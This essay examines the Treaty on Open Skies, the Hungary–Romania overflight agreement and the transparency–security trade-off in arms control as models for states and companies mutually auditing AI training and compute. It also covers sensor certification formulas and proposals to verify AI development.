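# The Treaty on Open Skies and other confidence-building measures as models for mutual auditing of AI

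## What mutual auditing is and how the Treaty on Open Skies came about

The Treaty on Open Skies is a 1992 agreement under which states fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph it. On one such flight, in August 2017, a Russian military Tupolev Tu-154 flew low over Washington with American permission. It passed near the White House, the Capitol and the Pentagon, through airspace that the United States had kept mostly closed since September 2001. Bell and Wier (2019), in *Open Skies Treaty*, recall the suspicion that followed when the flight became public. The US Air Force flew the same kind of mission over Russia.

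Mutual auditing is an arrangement in which each party checks the other's activities under rules both have accepted. Open Skies is a clear example because its rules are so detailed. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block, 1999), a US Defense Department history, describes a typical mission. The visiting crew submits its route at least 24 hours before take-off and lets the host country's technicians inspect the aircraft and its cameras. Host officials join the flight, and the host gets a copy of the pictures.

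States also monitor each other without permission or help from the other side, using their own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence. These are called national technical means. The first American spy satellite programme, CORONA, began in 1960. The Soviet Union had no say in what the cameras covered and received no copies of the images.

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a specific, existing obligation. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites. Moscow offered three inspections a year, while Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

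A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed step, such as giving notice or admitting observers, that reduces fear of hostile intent without itself limiting weapons. The Vienna Document, a set of such measures for Europe, relies on exchanges of military data and local ground inspections, according to the Berlin research centre BITS (2018). A government that finds its neighbour's brigades where the neighbour reported them has less reason to expect an attack, even though it has not checked compliance with any limit on brigades.

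In practice these categories overlap. A photograph of a tank depot is evidence about compliance if a treaty caps tanks, but otherwise it can only reassure or alarm. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues conclude in *Open Skies* (2004), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that the role of Open Skies depends on which measure states attach it to. They describe how it gradually changed from a 1950s inspection scheme meant to prepare for disarmament into a confidence-building measure in the 1990s. Writers still classify it differently. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, lists the treaty under observation and verification.

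### From Eisenhower's proposal to the first treaty flights

In a speech at a four-power summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet delegation that their two countries give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and facilities for photographing them from the air. He gave the fear of surprise attack as his reason. Dunay and colleagues find little sign of preparatory work behind the speech and think it plausible that Washington knew the Soviets would refuse. The Soviet leadership suspected a cover for espionage and rejected the proposal.

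The United States photographed Soviet territory anyway. A year before the Geneva summit, Eisenhower had approved the high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft later called the U-2. It made its first long-range flight over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and Clear and Block count 23 more over the following four years. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot one down and put the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial as a spy. The United States then stopped the flights, but it now had the CORONA satellite program, and by the late 1960s satellites did the work better than aircraft and at less political risk. The two superpowers could therefore manage without an Open Skies agreement, but most of their allies had no satellites and were not being offered any.

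Little came of the idea for a quarter of a century. In 1978 France suggested aerial or satellite surveillance of Europe, without result. The Soviet position changed at a conference on confidence-building measures held in Stockholm from 1984 to 1986. Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, arrived 20 days before the conference closed and announced that his government would accept inspection from the air as well as on the ground.

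President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies on 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University. His administration had first considered a bilateral deal with Moscow. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, argued for a wider one, and Bush addressed his offer to all members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He presented it as a test of whether the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's new policy of openness was real. Gorbachev agreed in September to negotiate.

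Delegations from 23 states met in Ottawa from 12 to 28 February 1990. The Berlin Wall had fallen three months earlier, and the foreign ministers who opened the conference were also thinking about German unification. The negotiators disagreed about whose aircraft would fly, what sensors they would carry, how many flights each state would accept and who would see the pictures. Some positions shifted slightly during a second round in Budapest, from 23 April to 10 May. Foreign ministers had kept 11 and 12 May free for a signing ceremony, but the negotiators had not agreed on a treaty by then.

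The talks then stopped for a year and a half, while German unification, the Gulf War and other arms control work took precedence. The pause made the treaty more useful. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had been negotiating a separate Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons within a defined area. Before signing it in 1990, the Soviet Union moved more than 55,000 pieces of equipment out of that area, including 16,400 battle tanks. CFE inspectors had no right to follow them. Dunay and colleagues point out that only national technical means could still monitor this equipment, and most of the parties had none. Open Skies, by contrast, would cover all Soviet territory, including the Far East.

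Two rounds of negotiations in Vienna, in November 1991 and January 1992, settled most of the remaining issues. The Soviet Union dissolved between the two rounds, and Russia took over its seat. Twenty-five states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

The treaty took nearly ten years to take effect because it first needed ratification by every state obliged to accept a large share of the flights. Russia and Belarus ratified it only on 2 November 2001, according to the Government of Canada's official status list, *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. It entered into force on 1 January 2002 with 26 parties, according to Boese's *Open Skies Treaty Enters Into Force*. In the meantime, the signatories had flown nearly 400 trial missions. Flights under treaty conditions became possible on 1 August 2002. Russia made the first on 8 August, over the United Kingdom, and flew over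 Germany the following week, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Flights Begin*.

### What the treaty is for, and who has used it

The treaty's preamble (Government of Canada, *Treaty On Open Skies*, 2002) says the flights should improve openness and transparency in military matters, make it easier to monitor compliance with existing or future arms control agreements, and strengthen the capacity for conflict prevention and crisis management. It also mentions possible later uses, such as protecting the environment.

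The treaty's central obligation is to accept a certain number of observation flights each year, in return for the right to conduct flights over other parties. A party may not refuse an overflight on national security grounds, so it cannot close a region to observation because the region is militarily sensitive. The treaty does not limit weapons, so a party can double its tank fleet without violating it.

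The case for such an agreement is that a large ground attack needs vehicles, fuel and troops in forward positions, which are hard to hide from a camera sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a truck. A government that can send an aircraft at short notice can check a rumour before it mobilises its own forces, and a government planning an attack knows its preparations may be photographed. Bell and Wier, who wrote in the treaty's defence, add that the routine itself is useful because officers from opposing sides have to inspect aircraft and solve air traffic problems together. That benefit is plausible but hard to measure. The argument about surprise attack also has limits, because an aircraft records only what is on the ground that day, and 30-centimetre images show equipment rather than intentions.

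Eight more states joined between 2002 and 2005, including Finland, Sweden and the Baltic states, bringing the membership to 34. By early 2019 the parties had flown 1,426 missions, more than 500 of them by the United States and its allies over Russia. *Treaty on Open Skies*, a reference page of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives totals of 95 to 100 missions a year for several years around 2010. Smaller states got their own images instead of depending on what an ally with satellites chose to show them. In the best-known case, in early 2014, the United States and its allies used more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia to photograph Russian forces. The flights documented the Russian movements but did not prevent the conflict. European governments could share the images without waiting for satellite intelligence to be declassified.

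Another American flight, over Ukraine in December 2018, shows how political a mission can be. Bell and Wier describe it as a way to collect shareable images after Russia attacked Ukrainian vessels in the Sea of Azov. NTI reports that Washington called the flight a demonstration of its commitment to Ukraine's defence, and that observers doubted the aircraft flew near the contested areas. If the observers were right, the flight mattered more as a show of support than as a source of images.

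The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021, after years of complaints about each other's compliance. The other 32 parties remain. Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry announced a Romanian flight over the country for September 2026, in cooperation with the Benelux countries, Spain and Portugal, according to the Bosnian news report *Od 7. do 11. septembra promatrački let iznad BiH* (RTV Slon, 2026). So the procedures still work, though between states that have much less to fear from each other than the United States and Russia do.

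### Why the question arises for AI

An AI model goes through two stages that an outsider might want to check. Training produces the model's capabilities by running very large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, step by step, so that its outputs improve. Deployment puts the model to use, inside a company or with the public. Both take compute, or processing power, which engineers often count in operations (FLOP), meaning single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. An AI data centre houses the chips, often many thousands of them, along with their power supply, cooling and network. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of the biggest American technology companies on compute clusters at some $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP.

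Rivals have reasons to want to see inside each other's AI projects. A government may worry that another state is training a system that will give that state a sudden military or economic advantage, much as Eisenhower feared a surprise attack. Companies have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a developer that delays a model for safety tests can lose customers to one that skips them. Waiting would be easier if the developer had proof that its competitor was testing too.

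The proposals differ in how much they would require. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, so that development would continue but each side would get warning. This is close to a confidence-building measure, although Daley's version also forbids undeclared runs above the threshold, which would need verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing a coalition led by the same two countries that would cap the size of training runs in FLOP and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Verification is a key part of that proposal because the parties do not trust each other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers the research side of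 such an agreement, on the grounds that better data and algorithms would keep AI advancing even if governments controlled every chip.

Opinions on feasibility differ more than these plans suggest. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, judges that states could, with serious effort, verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years. Daley agrees that a large cluster is a visible industrial installation. But chips are dual-use, meaning the same ones may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or military programmes, and an inspector checking which of these is running may learn much that the host has good reason to hide. Daley thinks it is still conjecture that monitoring a determined state could reveal how the chips are used without also revealing its secrets. He also doubts that a country would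 accept monitoring at all if it expected its lead in AI to become permanent.

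## Deciding whether rivals can afford to be inspected

A government that admits a rival's inspectors can prove that it is keeping an agreement, but the visit may also show the rival where to strike or what to copy. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes a 1951 CIA report on a possible disarmament deal with the Soviet Union. The CIA's analysts expected more thorough inspections to make it harder for Moscow to hide weapons, but also to reveal more American secrets. They recommended limiting inspections, although they saw no other way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

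Officials sometimes quantify how much inspection they can tolerate. According to Dunay and colleagues, when the United States prepared for the Open Skies talks in 1989, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one Warsaw Pact overflight a week, with enough notice, would not put sensitive programmes at unacceptable risk. The Warsaw Pact still had to decide whether so few flights would reassure it.

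### Why rivals so rarely agree to inspection

Two states that arm against each other both spend money on it, so some agreement to limit arms should usually leave both better off. Few such agreements exist. Coe and Vaynman think the common explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by giving the other side enough access. Their account of why states withhold this access has five steps.

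1. A deal saves both sides the cost of arming and of responding to it. Part of that saving can reward the state that might otherwise arm, for as long as it complies.
2. That state will comply only if the other side is likely enough to catch it cheating. The faster it could arm, and the more it would gain, the higher the chance of detection has to be.
3. Satellites and spies sometimes provide this chance on their own. Where they do not, the state has to open itself to inspection.
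4. Inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the deal, such as the layout of a base's defences. This helps their government in a war or an arms race.
5. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The other state sees this coming and refuses.

A deal that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if the least access that deters cheating is no greater than the most access that is safe. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off. They show that without it, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Only one state can arm in their main model, but they show in an online appendix that the main results hold when both can, as in mutual auditing.

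### A worked example

The condition for honest behaviour in the model, leaving out a small discount for delay, is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt. S is the reward a cheater forfeits, G is how much more it gets from succeeding than from being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The bracket adds the two ways a cheater can lose the reward: the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or it fails and the other side notices.

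With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, the right-hand side is 8 and the left-hand side is 2 + 18τ. The observing state therefore needs a detection chance, τ, of at least one third to be reassured.

Suppose the observing state needs a 33 percent chance of detection, and satellites alone give it 10 percent. Inspections can raise that chance, but every extra 10 percentage points expose unrelated secrets worth 3 units to the observing state. The observed state will accept exposing at most 6 units, so it will tolerate inspections only up to a detection chance of 30 percent. There is no deal because this is less than the observing state needs.

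If the observed state covers unrelated equipment, its exposure halves to 1.5 units for every 10 points. Its limit rises to 50 percent, so both states can accept any arrangement between 33 and 50 percent. Covers may also make cheating harder to spot, and inspectors would then need extra visits to reach the same detection chance, which would cancel part of the gain. In some cases, covers are not enough to make an agreement possible. If a secret attempt had a 0.15 chance of success instead of 0.1, with everything else unchanged, the observing state would need a detection chance of about 59 percent, which is above the observed state's 50 percent limit.

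In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspections revealed. Satellites could not reliably track the missiles' mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. The second round produced narrower inspections and a sensor for use at a missile factory. The sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

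Coe and Vaynman name three other things that could help: a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, sensors good enough to make entry unnecessary, and an open society, which has fewer secrets for an inspector to come across. A neutral inspector would help only if neither side could infiltrate the inspection team or distort its findings.

### The evidence from Iraq and the interwar years

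Infiltration was a real problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Some of the disputed sites were palaces where Saddam lived. Inspectors also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons programmes and protecting him. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

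In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor construction. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspectors, because a country could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert civilian aircraft factories to military use. The Allies had shown that such inspection was feasible by carrying it out in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept it at home. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and it feared that if France found out, France would stop trusting the British guarantee of its security.

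This evidence is most convincing where archives show officials weighing the risk, as in the British case. It is harder to say how much the trade-off explains overall. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not show what share of failed deals the trade-off caused. They also judge the trade-off's severity largely by what policymakers said and believed, and a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can still cite security as its reason.

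Several scholars examine motives before monitoring. Weisiger (2024) starts *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* by asking why adversaries negotiate at all. States may want an advantage as well as disarmament or stability, and Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds all three aims in the Nixon administration's handling of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. In *No Losers*, Perkovich argues that domestic politics that punish compromise helped to undo the nuclear agreements, as did new technologies and rivalries among more than two powers.

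Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition is so strong because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy the hawks. They add that people who believe in nuclear superiority should still want to get it as cheaply as possible. The second reply is weaker, because the other side would have to sign a treaty that kept it inferior.

### How the technology changes the odds

The size of the overlap depends partly on what the inspectors are looking at. Vaynman later examined this with a co-author across 24 weapons technologies, from early firearms to drones. They rated how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, going by a technology's physical features, the way states develop and deploy it, and the speed of conversion. They also rated how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to see more. If the technology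 is everywhere, each visit exposes more unrelated military and commercial secrets. The two authors expect these results:

| Military and civilian uses | Spread of the technology | Prospects for agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Best, with few obstacles | Long-range missiles since about 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Moderate, with intrusive inspections | Production of nuclear material |
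| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Moderate, with restricted inspections or none | Warships, combat aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Worst, with almost no workable deal | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since the 1970s |

They place AI in the last group too. The one agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

Space technology moved from the best group to the worst. In 1967 the superpowers could ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections, because early satellites did few jobs and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites served both armies and businesses. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the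 American Space Shuttle.

Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But they stand apart from most other military activity, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use international inspectors to copy their nuclear industry's methods. They raised no wider military objection and saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

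Missiles are a less clear case. A proposed freeze failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s its missiles stood in hardened silos that looked nothing like space launch sites, and the superpowers agreed on limits without inspections. The study of dual-use technology attributes the agreement mainly to the visible difference between the two kinds of rocket, while Coe and Vaynman's earlier article credits better satellites. The two changes came within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

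The groups also differ greatly in size. Only two of the 29 cases are in the group with the best prospects, even though technologies that changed groups over time count as more than one case. The predictions are useful for identifying which problem a negotiator will face, but they don't give the probability of success.

### Why Moscow refused in 1955 and agreed by 1992

In 1955 the Soviet Union had far more to lose from aerial photography than the United States did. It was a closed society, and American planners lacked accurate locations for many of their potential targets in a nuclear war. The photographs would have supplied those locations, though Dunay and colleagues doubt that any American politician was planning such a war. Eisenhower offered little in return, because Moscow wanted disarmament and his plan limited no weapons. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Dunay and colleagues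 cite, accepts that Eisenhower feared surprise attack, but also sees the proposal as part of a campaign to discredit Soviet peace overtures.

All this fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, but the reasons Premier Nikolai Bulganin gave to the Supreme Soviet fit it less well. He complained that the flights would reveal too little, because both countries were so large that anything could be hidden and because the plan ignored forces and weapons stationed in other countries, where the United States was building a network of bases. A public speech is poor evidence of what worried him in private, but this one means that the case for the theory in 1955 rests more on Moscow's circumstances than on what the Soviet government said.

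By the 1980s American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory for more than twenty years, so inspection flights would reveal less that was new, at least to Washington. Soviet negotiators in Stockholm nevertheless called aerial inspection legalised intelligence gathering until shortly before they accepted it in 1986. Dunay and colleagues think the Soviets most likely changed position because Gorbachev had won a struggle within the leadership. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar reassessment during the INF talks, when Soviet political leaders concluded that the military was resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In March 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze offered inspections without a right of refusal for the coming talks on conventional forces.

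Open Skies also gave Moscow the right to fly over the United States and Canada, which it could not get any other way. That right mattered to Soviet strategists and helped to balance the opening of the Soviet Far East. Even so, the two rounds of talks in 1990 ended without a treaty.

The deadlock ended after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991. When negotiators met in Vienna that September, the Soviet delegation had no new instructions but was so sure of receiving them that it negotiated as if it had them. The trade-off helps explain why Soviet resistance weakened over the 1980s. It explains the end of the deadlock less well, because the coup changed who held power in Moscow without changing what aerial photographs could reveal.

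### Hungary and Romania fly first

Hungary and Romania agreed on a smaller version of Open Skies while the larger talks were stuck. Their main dispute was over the large Hungarian minority in Romania. For 35 years, membership of the Warsaw Pact had kept Hungary from properly addressing that minority's problems. As the alliance fell apart, the tension threatened to return.

Romania proposed a bilateral agreement to Hungary soon after the Budapest round of May 1990. Hungary declined at first because it was due to host the next multilateral round and did not want to undercut it. Hungary accepted in January 1991, when a wider treaty looked impossible without a change in the Soviet position. The delegations worked from the draft of the multilateral treaty. They settled the main text in three days in Budapest and eight annexes in two and a half days in Bucharest. The two countries signed the agreement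 on 11 May 1991.

Each country could make four flights a year over the other, at 24 hours' notice. A flight could last up to three hours or cover up to 1,200 kilometres, whichever came first. The observing country chose whether to use its own aircraft or its neighbour's. Host officials could inspect the aircraft for up to eight daylight hours beforehand. The host could set a minimum safe altitude, or propose another route or time, for flights near hazards such as nuclear power stations and firing ranges. A double camera recorded two identical films, which a joint team developed in the host country, and each side kept one. A joint commission handled disputes.

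The agreement set no limit on how sharp the pictures could be. A plausible reason, based on Coe and Vaynman's theory, is that the two countries had been in the same alliance for decades and flew similar Soviet-made aircraft, so detailed photographs had fewer military secrets to reveal. Having no limit also spared them the complicated tests that the later multilateral treaty uses to enforce its own.

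On 29 June 1991 a Romanian Antonov An-30 made a demonstration flight over Hungary and Romania, while observers from the multilateral talks followed in a second aircraft. Hungarian officials had checked the An-30 in under three hours, helped by long experience with the type. Over Hungary it photographed sites including a military college and an abandoned Soviet airfield from 1,500 metres, and the pictures showed details of 10 to 15 centimetres. Rain and low cloud over Romania forced it down to 200 to 250 metres, where the pictures showed details of 2 to 3 centimetres. The crew, which had obsolete instruments and no detailed maps of the sites, navigated poorly and passed over some sites as many as four times, which the agreement would have forbidden on a regular flight. A slight focusing fault and the bad weather spoiled some of the pictures.

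The two countries had flown more than 30 missions by the end of 1998. About 80 to 85 percent of the images were of good quality. Hungary spent roughly €5,000 a flight, mostly on fuel, because it could use training flights that its air force needed anyway. France had supplied cameras and developing machines, and it donated surplus film. The Hungarian delegation used the technical experience to prepare for the next round of the multilateral talks.

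Dunay and colleagues judge that the flights undoubtedly helped to solve problems between the two countries and improve their relations. But both governments also wanted to align themselves with the West, which gave them a separate reason to settle their quarrels. A fair test would compare them with a similar pair of neighbours that flew no such missions, and Dunay and colleagues do not include that comparison.

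### Whether inspection only follows a thaw

If states accept inspection only when relations are already improving, the success of these agreements proves little about rivals who still fear each other. The historical record gives this objection some support. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight of any kind. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable.

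The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) is more sceptical. It credits the book with showing that the United States has lost out for a century by expecting its partners to keep their word, and places it in the tradition of Colin Gray's *House of Cards* (1992), subtitled *Why Arms Control Must Fail*.

The best reply is to compare negotiations among the same states in the same years, which holds the political climate constant. The interwar powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on long-range missiles, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were making little progress. The difficulty of monitoring can explain why the missile talks succeeded and the anti-satellite talks did not, whereas a thaw in relations cannot. Arguments over inspection also delayed the INF treaty after negotiators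 had settled its other main terms.

These comparisons show that workable inspection affects which agreements states sign, but not that it makes rivals trust each other. Any agreement may still require a political opening, though the rivals need not become friends. In January 1996, two months after the peace settlement, the former enemies in Bosnia accepted intrusive military inspections. Dunay and colleagues attribute their cooperation to war fatigue and a rough balance of forces.

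A thaw can also be a good time to sign an agreement because it may not last. The 2014 flights over Ukraine and Russia took place under a treaty signed in a more hopeful period, although a party can leave once relations have soured.

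## Agreeing on the territory, the aircraft and the sensors

States that accept the idea of observation flights still have to agree on where the aircraft may go, who supplies it and how much its cameras may record. In the Open Skies talks, the answers depended on each other, because Moscow was willing to open more territory once it had more control over the aircraft.

### Opening the whole territory

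The Soviet Union drafted rules for the Ottawa conference of February 1990 that would have let a state exclude areas from observation on grounds of national security. The draft also allowed temporary closures of training areas and space launch sites. Later the Soviet delegation asked for a minimum flight altitude of 10,000 metres over nuclear power stations, chemical plants and densely populated areas. The national security exemption would have removed most of the treaty's value, because governments would have first excluded the sites their neighbours most wanted to see. Dunay and colleagues report that even Moscow's allies did not support the exemption.

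The Soviet side also wanted flights over military bases that the parties kept in non-party countries, such as the American bases in the Philippines. The United States refused, and the host countries would also have had to agree. Soviet negotiators dropped the demand late in the talks. Bulganin had already complained in 1955 that such bases were left out.

Under the final rule a state opens its entire territory, apart from a 10-kilometre strip along its borders with non-parties. It may restrict a flight only for flight safety, public safety or environmental protection, under the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules on hazardous airspace. The US State Department repeats four times in its article-by-article analysis that the term "hazardous airspace" does not permit closures for national security, evidently because it expected senators to worry about the wording. Sideways-looking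 cameras can also photograph a hazardous area from outside it.

Trial flights in the 1990s showed that governments took the rule seriously. Aircraft passed over the White House, the Space Shuttle launch sites at Cape Canaveral and Russian missile silos. One flight over Frankfurt airport stopped all other traffic there for about an hour and a half, and Dunay and colleagues doubt that anyone will repeat it.

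Some territory still stayed out of reach for years, because the host first has to name airfields and maximum flight distances for each region. According to Spitzer's *Cooperative transparency* (2019), the United States opened Hawaii in 2007 but did not submit the declarations for its remaining islands, including Guam with its large military base, until 2016. Spitzer also lists disputes over minimum flight heights, for example around Moscow and in Norway and Canada, some of which arose from differences in national air traffic rules. A high minimum height leaves an area formally open but makes the pictures less sharp, so even a narrow safety exception can limit what an observer learns.

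### The taxi option

Shevardnadze and the American secretary of state, James Baker, reached a bargain that Dunay and colleagues date to early October 1990. The Soviet Union agreed to open all its territory, including previously prohibited airspace. In return, the observed state gained the right to supply the aircraft, an arrangement known as the taxi option.

The Soviet military feared that other states would hide prohibited sensors in their aircraft. Inspectors can examine the cameras they are shown, but proving that a large jet contains nothing else is much harder. Using the host's own aircraft, called a taxi aircraft, removes that worry, but the host could then supply poor cameras or leave some out. The United States and others therefore insisted that taxi aircraft carry every permitted sensor, working at the resolution the treaty allows, so for these aircraft the sensor limits are a minimum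 standard as well as a maximum.

Dunay and colleagues say the taxi option was decisive in winning the Soviet military's consent. Russia later found it inconvenient to supply the aircraft every time, partly because a host that does so also pays to operate it. In July 2002, when its only certified aircraft were medium-range Antonov An-30s, Russia announced that it would not normally provide aircraft for flights starting from Ulan-Ude in Siberia. Russia also let France, the United Kingdom and the United States use other aircraft for three flights from near Moscow in 2002 and 2003.

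The option had a drawback for smaller states too. Most of them wanted to fly over Russia, and if Russia usually supplied the aircraft, they had less reason to buy and equip their own.

### What each sensor may show

Western governments began with a long list of sensors. Their draft of May 1990 included devices for sampling air, measuring gravity and detecting magnetic fields. The Soviet Union would accept only optical cameras and a radar that could not separate objects less than 10 metres apart. Baker and Shevardnadze narrowed the gap in August 1990 by agreeing that the sensors should work in all weather, which in practice meant including radar. The final set has four kinds of sensor:

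| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it can show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 cm | Whether a vehicle is a tank or a truck; types of aircraft and ships | Cannot reliably show the model of a tank; need daylight and a view below the clouds |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | A live view for the crew, in colour if wanted | In the early systems, usually less sharp than film |
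| Infrared scanner | 50 cm, at a temperature difference of 3 °C | Warm engines, working factories and fuel levels in tanks, by day or night | Cannot see through clouds or roofs |
| Radar | 3 m | Buildings, airports and ships, through cloud and darkness | Cannot reliably detect single vehicles |

The 30-centimetre limit for cameras is less sharp than it sounds, because it corresponds to about 60 centimetres in ordinary terms. Specialists in aerial photography usually measure resolution on a pattern of black and white bars, adding the width of one black bar to that of the equally wide white gap next to it. In June 1992, three months after the signing, the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), the Vienna body in which all treaty parties are represented, decided to count only the width of a single bar.

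Dunay and colleagues reproduce a table, based on American sources from the 1970s and 1980s, of the resolution an analyst needs for different tasks. By the usual definition of resolution, it takes about 1.5 metres to detect a vehicle, 60 centimetres to tell a tank from a truck, 30 centimetres to name the model of tank and 6 centimetres to describe details such as the calibre of its gun. If the OSCC had kept that definition, the cameras could have identified tank models. Many participants were disappointed when they found out that the cameras could not. A German delegate and a technical adviser told Dunay and colleagues that some of the drafters may have meant the coarser figure all along.

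Negotiators chose a limit that allows observers to recognise major weapons, and so count the tanks at a depot, but not to analyse the weapons' design. The cameras also take overlapping pictures, which let analysts work out the height of objects and so identify them more reliably.

The other limits were shaped more by the technology and politics of the time. Western states wanted infrared sensors for northern winters, when daylight is short and faint. Spitzer describes the 50-centimetre infrared limit as a compromise between the resolution of the optical cameras and what commercial infrared sensors could then achieve from about 1,000 metres. The 3-metre radar limit lies between the 10 metres the Soviet Union offered and the finer resolution Western states wanted. After early trials, some participants doubted that 3-metre radar images held enough information to justify their cost.

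### Certifying a camera

A limit on resolution is useful only if the parties can measure it. Resolution depends on the camera, the lens, the film, any filter and the height of the aircraft. The OSCC therefore turned this limit into a limit on height, which anyone on board can check in flight. During certification, the parties jointly examine the aircraft and its sensors to establish the lowest height at which each combination of equipment may operate.

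The state that owns the aircraft invites the other treaty members to inspect it, giving at least 60 days' notice. Each may send up to four people, and the owner can cap the total at 40. The visitors first examine the aircraft and its equipment on the ground. The crew then flies over a calibration target at least five times with each combination of equipment, at the height where it expects a resolution of exactly 30 centimetres.

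The target has 19 pairs of black bars on a white background. The widest bars measure 50 centimetres and the narrowest 6.25, and each pair is about 11 percent narrower than the one before. Ten inspectors from different countries study the negatives with a magnifier, and each picks the narrowest pair that still appears as two separate bars. The organisers discard the highest and lowest estimates and average the other eight.

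The result then goes into a formula from the OSCC's Decision 3:

Hmin = (1/n) × Σ [Hi × (La/Li) × (Ka/Ki)^0.45]

- Hmin is the lowest permitted height, and n is the number of test images, at least five. The symbol Σ means that the values for all the images are added up.
- Hi is the height of the aircraft when it took image i.
- La is the agreed resolution of 30 centimetres, and Li is the resolution measured on the image.
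- Ka is the agreed contrast of 0.4, and Ki is the contrast measured on the image.

Suppose a camera resolves 20 centimetres from 1,000 metres in all five images, at the standard contrast. The contrast term then equals 1, and the lowest permitted height is 1,000 × 30/20 = 1,500 metres, where the camera resolves 30 centimetres.

The formula corrects for contrast because bars are easier to tell apart when black and white differ strongly. The target has one large black panel and one large white panel for measuring this difference. If C is the ratio of the light the film received from the white panel to the light it received from the black one, then K = (C − 1)/(C + 1). A ratio of 2.3 gives the standard value of about 0.4. The exponent, 0.45, comes from laboratory tests of several lenses.

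If haze lowers the measured contrast to 0.3 and the camera still resolves 20 centimetres from 1,000 metres, it would resolve finer detail on a clear day, so the correction raises the minimum altitude to about 1,710 metres. If the contrast is 0.5, the test overstates the camera's performance, and the minimum falls to about 1,360 metres. Without the correction, a state could gain permission to fly lower by testing its camera in haze.

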